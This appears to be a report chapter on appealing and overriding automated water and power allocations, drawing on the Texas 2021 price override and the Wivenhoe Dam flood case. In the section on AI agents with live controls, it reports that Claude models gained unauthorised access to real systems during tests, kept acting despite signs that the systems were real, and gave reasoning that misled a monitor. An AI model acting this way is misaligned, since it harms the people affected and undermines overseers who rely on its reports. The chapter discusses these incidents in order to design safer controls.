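Users harmed by the same faulty method need to be able to challenge it together. If a challenge costs 50,000 and 200 farmers have each lost 2,000, suing alone would cost any of them more than they lost, but together they would pay 250 each. In the 2016 hearing, California combined the water availability questions in two districts' cases because both depended on the same model. Masood's case led to an order covering all of Telangana's cancelled cards, whereas the women who sued individually had to prove their own eligibility. The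 main difficulty is that users' interests may conflict. Farmers in A and B might agree that a forecast is wrong but disagree about who should get the extra water.

Publicly funded experts would help users who can't pay for their own. The California districts had lawyers who could question the state's witnesses about missing data and double counting. A small farmer would get much less out of a published spreadsheet. The authority could pay for an engineer through a small charge on all water users, but the users or an independent body should choose the engineer.

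### Appeals in an emergency

Officials can reasonably object that appeals slow them down when they need to act quickly. In the 2021 water year, California's state and federal water projects released more than 2 million acre-feet from storage to protect water quality and maintain flows in the Delta, according to the State Water Resources Control Board's *Water Unavailability Methodology for the Delta Watershed* (2022). When users take water out of turn, the projects have to release more. If the board had given each of the 6,600 rights holders a one-day hearing before issuing its orders, one hearing officer would have needed about 26 years.

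The procedure for appealing an allocation can depend on how soon the harm becomes permanent, so a right to appeal doesn't have to mean a full hearing before every decision.

| Decision | Time before lasting harm | Suitable way to contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting homes to save the grid | Minutes or hours | Challenge the priority list in advance, and seek compensation afterwards |
| Withholding water during a heatwave | Days | Get enough water to keep crops alive, and a ruling within two days |
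| Cancelling a household's food support | Days | Keep receiving food until an official has checked the facts |
| Setting districts' shares for the season | Weeks or months | See the draft shares and have a hearing before planting |
| Choosing the method for future shortages | Often years | Question the method's designers at a full hearing, with expert help |

Disputes about the method take the longest to settle, but this can usually be done between emergencies. The 2016 hearing exposed serious faults in California's model in three days. The board then had almost five years before it published the next version, in the middle of another drought. When users complained that the board kept changing the method after adopting it, the board said it had to make revisions partly because the emergency had left so little time to develop the method.

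## Overriding an automated allocation

Even a quick appeal takes a day or two, and some allocations cause damage within hours or seconds. An override is faster because an authorized person immediately stops or replaces the system's decision. It is also riskier, since that person may act on incomplete information before anyone else can check their decision.

### What a working override needs

An override works only if a person notices the problem, understands it, has the authority and enough time to act, and has a safe alternative. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that overseers need enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do it. They warn that poor design can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to prevent it.

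If each of the five conditions held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, an override would work only 59 percent of the time. Improving the strongest conditions achieves little if another is weak. For example, a better alarm is of little use to an engineer who needs a supervisor's permission and can't reach the supervisor at night.

| Condition | Grid disturbance (seconds) | Flood (hours) | Drought (months) |
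|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the problem | Often only after equipment has disconnected | Usually, though gauges and forecasts may disagree | Not always, because the forecast may be biased |
| Understands it | Rarely in time | In part, by running models | Usually, with good records and outside experts |
| Has authority | Only if someone granted it beforehand | The engineer on duty needs it already | A board or court can decide, but users may dispute it |
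| Has time | No | Enough for a few decisions | Yes, until farmers plant |
| Has a safe alternative | Only one prepared in advance | Limited by the dam and the river channel | Several, but most take water from somebody |

Drought gives people the most time to override an automated allocation, but they may still have no good alternative. When California's forecasters learned in March 2021 that the soil was dry, for example, they had no model of their own that could use the information.

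Switching a program off isn't always safe either. If an engineer stops the basin authority's program once it has opened the gates ahead of a flood, the gates may stay open after the storm and drain water that farmers need in summer.

### When nobody has time to approve

Human approval can't protect a process that ends before anyone can read the alarm, because a protection system that had to wait for approval would act too late. In the Iberian blackout, the first three large losses of generation came within about 21 seconds. In that time, a British engineer using the upgraded older software could send two instructions but would have no time left to work out what was wrong.

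Texas grid operators had slightly longer to act on 15 February 2021, during the winter storm that caused the state's mass outages. The grid has to stay close to 60 hertz, the rate at which its current alternates, and can run at 59.4 hertz for up to nine minutes before it fails. That morning it spent just over four minutes at or below 59.4 hertz, according to the Supreme Court of Texas' *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024). Operators could act in time because their protocols already called for rolling blackouts at the highest alert level.

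For faster events, people have to decide beforehand. They can set limits on a program, such as how far it can move a gate in an hour. They can install automatic protection that disconnects equipment or customers when a measurement crosses a threshold. They can also choose a default allocation for when the program fails or produces an implausible plan. For example, the basin's gates could keep to the last approved schedule whenever a new plan would cut a district's water by more than a fifth overnight, which would give an engineer until morning to check the plan.

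These measures can be wrong too, as the automatic disconnections in Spain showed. Engineers can correct them only between emergencies, by studying past events and changing the settings.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes matching the human role to the type of decision. A system could stabilise the grid alone where people are too slow, provided it has preset safety limits and a fallback. People would supervise routine operation and step in when necessary. For decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service, the system would need approval before acting. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits. This division is sensible, but one event can involve all four arrangements within an hour, so staff need to know at each moment whether the system requires their approval to act.

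### How people respond to automated advice

Operators who have time to judge a program's advice can make two opposite mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow the advice even when ignoring it would lead to a better decision. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to distrust a program's advice, often after seeing a single error that people would forgive in a human adviser, according to *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022).

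Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right. An operator who accepts them all makes 10 mistakes. A more sceptical operator rejects 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations but also 15 of the right ones, and so makes 17. If accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the sceptical operator's mistakes do 35 units of harm and the other operator's do 100. A test that counts only the errors operators catch, or only their overall accuracy, would not measure this difference.

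*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports an experiment that measured how often pilots wrongly accepted an AI's advice. Pilots had to choose an airport, and the researchers counted picking Hanover without considering the air traffic there as over-reliance. Pilots who received a recommendation were six times as likely to do this as pilots without AI. The published statistics fit groups of eight, in which six pilots with recommendations and one without AI over-relied. With so few pilots, the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.92 to 39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

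A third group received no recommendation, but the software highlighted possible problems at each airport. About four of the group's eight pilots over-relied on the software. A difference that large from the group without AI would arise by chance about 14 percent of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that highlighting problems also misleads people.

Explaining an automated recommendation may not help people decide when to override it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations from an AI. Their decisions were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

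There is less evidence from grid and water control. GridOptions, the Dutch switching tool, gives evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say this reduces both kinds of mistake. That is plausible, but the operators' trial did not include poor plans, which a convincing test would need.

Researchers in other fields have built most of what such a test needs. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated control room for a chemical plant. One group works from alarms and written procedures, while the other also sees AI suggestions that identify the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounds. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a medical experiment in which each participant received nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones.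 The researchers put the incorrect ones in borderline cases to make them look realistic.

Three wrong recommendations in a test are enough to compare groups but too few to certify one person, because someone who accepts bad advice a fifth of the time would still reject all three about half the time.

### Losing the skill to take over

People also get worse at a job they rarely do. Suppose four engineers each make 250 gate decisions a year, and a program then takes over all but 1 percent of them. Each engineer is left with two or three a year, and those are likely to be the hardest because they are the ones the program can't handle.

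This loss is hard to see while the program works. The first engineers to use it still remember how to run the river by hand, but their successors may never have done it. For example, people who join Swissgrid's control room now will learn the job with the Optimizer already buying power automatically.

Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in simulator training and exercises. An engineer can practise on twenty simulated floods in a week, while a real river might flood once in five years. But a simulator includes only the problems its designers thought of, so it is still useful for engineers to spend an occasional day running the real gates by hand, even if this wastes a little water.

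### Texas overrides its market software

On the same February day in 2021, Texas officials overrode a pricing formula. Generators there earn money only for the electricity they produce, so the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), used a fixed formula to raise the price as reserves ran low. The price was supposed to approach its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour when a shortage forced operators to cut off customers, but at times it fell to about $1,200. ERCOT had to hold some power in reserve to keep the grid stable, and it believed the formula was lowering the price as if those reserves meant the blackouts had ended.

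The state's Public Utility Commission held an emergency meeting that evening and ordered ERCOT to make prices reflect the blackouts. The order also covered prices already charged, but a second order the next day dropped that part. ERCOT's staff raised the price to $9,000 by entering a value by hand.

The case for intervening was strong because the formula was producing the opposite of its intended signal. The higher price gave generators a reason to produce and large users a reason to cut back, but it is less clear how much this helped, because almost half of the state's generating equipment had frozen. The commission's new chairman, Arthur D'Andrea, later described the problem as "more physical than market-based" (Watson, 2021).

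The larger dispute is over when the override should have ended. At 11:55 p.m. on 17 February, ERCOT withdrew its last instruction to cut off customers, but it kept the price at $9,000 until the morning of 19 February. Potomac Economics (2021), the market's independent monitor, concluded that the commission's order required the intervention to stop when the outages did. It estimated that electricity was overpriced by $16 billion during the extra day and a half. By 18 February, the normal rules would have produced an average price below $1,000, according to the consulting firm London Economics International.

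Customers lost less than $16 billion because many Texas utilities had already bought power at fixed prices or owned power plants. A utility that needed 100 megawatts for 32 hours would pay $28.8 million at $9,000 per megawatt-hour and $3.2 million at $1,000, a difference of $25.6 million. If it had already bought 90 of the 100 megawatts at a fixed price, the higher price would add only about $2.6 million to its costs.

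Potomac Economics therefore calculated how much money would change hands in ERCOT's accounts if the commission accepted all its corrections. The total was $5.1 billion:

- about $3.2 billion between buyers and sellers of electricity
- about $1 billion in payments to generators for electricity that nobody needed
- about $0.9 billion from a separate error, in which ERCOT had priced reserves above $9,000.

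Only the first two, about $4.2 billion, came from holding the price too long. That figure leaves out contracts settled elsewhere, and it represents money transferred from buyers to sellers. The transfers still did lasting harm, because some utilities went bankrupt.

On 5 March the commission refused to change the prices. D'Andrea argued that companies had already made decisions based on them and that it was "nearly impossible to unscramble this sort of egg". A correction meant to protect consumers might bankrupt a city utility that had insured itself in another market. Potomac Economics acknowledged this problem, which had grown as more contracts settled at the high price. It still urged the commission to correct at least the two smaller items, because even utilities that had bought enough power in advance could not protect themselves against them.

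The power company Luminant, which said it had lost a billion dollars, challenged the orders in court. An appeals court ruled in 2023 that the commission had no authority to set prices in a competitive market. In June 2024 the Supreme Court of Texas unanimously reversed that ruling. It held that the commission could override the formula because its duty to keep the grid reliable could justify departing from competitive prices. The court declined to second-guess whether the orders had been necessary, and it did not decide whether $9,000 was the right price after power was restored.

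The court also rejected the commission's argument that nobody could challenge the orders because they had expired. It reasoned that short-term rules would otherwise escape review.

*Court Rejects Billion-Dollar Legal Challenge to PUC Rates During Winter Storm Uri* (Curriden, 2024) reports that ERCOT later adopted a rule that automatically set the price at $9,000 whenever a supply shortage cut off consumers. The state has since lowered the general price cap to $5,000. With a written rule, officials no longer have to improvise during a blackout, and companies know beforehand what will happen to prices.

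### The Wivenhoe Dam flood

In January 2011, engineers were managing Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, and a smaller dam above it with flood models and a written manual, but no AI. They had hours or days to make decisions. The manual's first priority was protecting the dams from collapse, followed by keeping urban areas dry and then keeping bridges open. The dams also stored the region's drinking water, so releasing too much before a storm that never came would have reduced the supply.

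After torrential rain, the engineers had to release a large volume of water to stop Wivenhoe Dam from overtopping. About half of the Brisbane River's catchment lies below the dam, and the released water met high flows from tributaries there. Large parts of Brisbane and Ipswich flooded. About 6,500 people and businesses joined a class action, arguing that the engineers should have used rainfall forecasts to release water days earlier.

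Seqwater, which owned the dams, employed two of the four engineers who ran the operation, and the state-owned company SunWater and the State of Queensland employed one each, according to a summary published by the law firm Maurice Blackburn (2019). In November 2019 a judge found negligence and assigned 50 percent of the liability to Seqwater, 30 percent to SunWater and 20 percent to the state. The main judgment ran to more than 1,500 pages and came almost nine years after decisions the engineers had made during single shifts.

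SunWater and the state settled, but Seqwater appealed and won. In *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), the NSW Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the engineers had to take forecasts into account, but disagreed about how. The judge had read the manual as requiring them to choose a strategy by predicting how high the lake would rise if they released nothing. On that reading, if inflow would raise the lake by two metres and planned releases would lower it by one, the engineers had to plan for the full two metres, which could call for larger releases sooner. The appeal court held that they could reasonably count the water they were releasing. Most of the negligence findings depended on the trial judge's reading.

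The court also applied a more lenient legal test than the one for ordinary defendants, who can be liable for failing to take the precautions a reasonable person would have taken. Under Queensland law, a public authority is liable only if its action was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. Even if the engineers had departed from the manual, that alone would not have met this test. In April 2022, Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

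SunWater and the state had agreed to pay 440 million Australian dollars, according to Lawyerly. InDaily Queensland's *Dam devastation* (2022) gives the same figure for the compensation that victims failed to win in the High Court. Both reports can be correct, because Seqwater's half of the liability would have been about as large as the half the others settled.

### How liability affects the decision to depart from a plan

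Suppose an engineer sees a 30 percent chance of a storm, and the manual tells staff to wait until it arrives before releasing water. Releasing water early is certain to cause $10 million of damage from flooded bridges and lost water. Waiting will cause $100 million of damage if the storm arrives, or $30 million on average. Releasing early is better for the region, but the engineer's employer may disagree.

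| What the employer has to pay for | Average cost of releasing early | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All damage | 10 million | 30 million | Releasing early |
| Only damage caused by departing from the manual | 10 million | 0 | Waiting |
| Only extremely unreasonable decisions | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The most dangerous rule for automated allocation is one under which courts or managers treat following the program as the safe choice, because it gives staff a reason to follow the program even when they believe it is wrong. The opposite rule, which blames staff whenever they follow bad advice, would encourage them to ignore the program.

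The Wivenhoe appeal moved Queensland's public authorities close to the third rule. That rule gives engineers room to use their judgement, but it also weakens the financial reason to judge well. The appeal also left flood victims with nothing from Seqwater. A public fund could compensate people harmed by a reasonable emergency decision without requiring them to prove fault. Engineers could then explain their choices candidly, and victims wouldn't have to wait a decade for compensation.

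The lenient test covers public authorities, so a private company hired to run the same gates might face the ordinary test and be less willing to depart from the manual. Insurance may not remove the fear of liability. SunWater lost a claim against its insurers over the class action, Insurance News reports. Officials can also face consequences other than liability. All three Texas commissioners resigned after the storm, although the courts eventually upheld their orders.

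### AI agents with live controls

The Texas formula and the Wivenhoe manual were fixed, so staff could work out the next step under each. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, which makes its next action harder to predict. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. According to the test instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

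Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the systems were real, and kept pursuing their tasks even when this could cause harm. One model stopped after it concluded that its target was real, but it usually continued when researchers reran the test from intermediate points.

The tests asked these models to attack a target, with the usual safeguards off, and did not give them control of water or electricity. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But developers will probably train and test any agent for a dam or a grid mostly in simulators, where a mistaken release causes no flood. If the agent later controls a real dam or grid and discounts the signs that it is real, it may take risks that are acceptable only in a simulation.

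The incidents also raise doubts about supervising an agent by reading its explanations. Anthropic first concluded from the models' written reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation, but later decided it should not have relied on those statements. One of its automated monitors would have missed the most serious incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A water authority should therefore use gauges the agent can't alter to check what it does to the river, and give less weight to the agent's own account.

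When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident as a simulation, newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for the model involved in the incident. A 30 percent failure rate would still be unacceptable for a dam operator.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) recommends limiting an agent's authority, what it can connect to and how much damage it can cause. In the basin, an agent could read every gauge and propose any schedule but could change the flow to a district by no more than 5 percent an hour. The gate's own controller, which the agent could not reprogram, would enforce the limit. Ten hourly cuts of 5 percent would still reduce the flow by 40 percent, so the controller would need a daily limit as well. A separate switch would disconnect the agent and restore the last approved schedule, and all these controls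 would work even if the agent did not recognise that the river was real.

### Designing an override

The authority has to establish who is in charge before an emergency. It could name the engineer on duty, with a deputy for each shift, and state which automated decisions that engineer may change alone. A 2023 Texas law similarly sets rules for how the state's Public Utility Commission may direct ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. The commission normally has to use a formal proceeding or a written decision by majority vote. It can give spoken orders in an emergency, but it has to define beforehand what counts as one.

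An override can have a clear chain of command and still be a bad decision, as the California dam releases of January 2025 showed. When there are hours to spare, a second person from outside that chain should have to approve it. The engineer on duty should be able to act alone if waiting would endanger lives.

The engineer should record the reason for the override when making it, even if only in a sentence such as "gauge 4 reads zero but the river is visibly high". If there isn't time, the system can save the readings and the engineer can add the reason within a day. Without that record, a later reviewer may judge the decision by its outcome rather than by what the engineer knew at the time.

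Staff need to rehearse taking control and refusing bad advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. If an engineer misses one faulty plan in five, there is an 89 percent chance that ten drills will include at least one miss. The drills should also include unusual plans that are correct, or staff may learn to reject anything surprising. A drill on live equipment needs a safeguard that stops the faulty plan from taking effect if the engineer approves it.

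Every override also needs an end date or a condition that ends it. The Texas order could have held the price at $9,000 until the last outage ended or for 24 hours, whichever came first, unless the commission renewed it. The software would then have restored the normal price by midnight on 17 February at the latest. Texas law limits emergency rules to 120 days, with one extension of up to 60 days, but that is far too long for a price that can cost buyers billions of dollars in a day. The return to normal must also be safe. For example, an override that closes a gate during a flood should not expire overnight and send a surge downstream without warning.

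Afterwards, someone other than the engineer should review the decision by replaying the system's original plan. Reviews should measure the size of gains and losses as well as count successes. Suppose engineers override 40 plans in a year, and the replays suggest that 25 of the changes gained 100,000 dollars each while 15 lost 300,000 each. Together, the overrides cost the basin a net 2 million dollars, even though most of them helped.

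The reviewer should also examine some plans that nobody overrode, because a list of bad overrides will not include an engineer who never intervenes. To detect abuse, the reviewer can check who gained from the overrides. If the same farm received extra water in nine of an engineer's ten overrides, the reviewer should compare the logged reasons with the gauge readings and ask the neighbouring farms what they saw.
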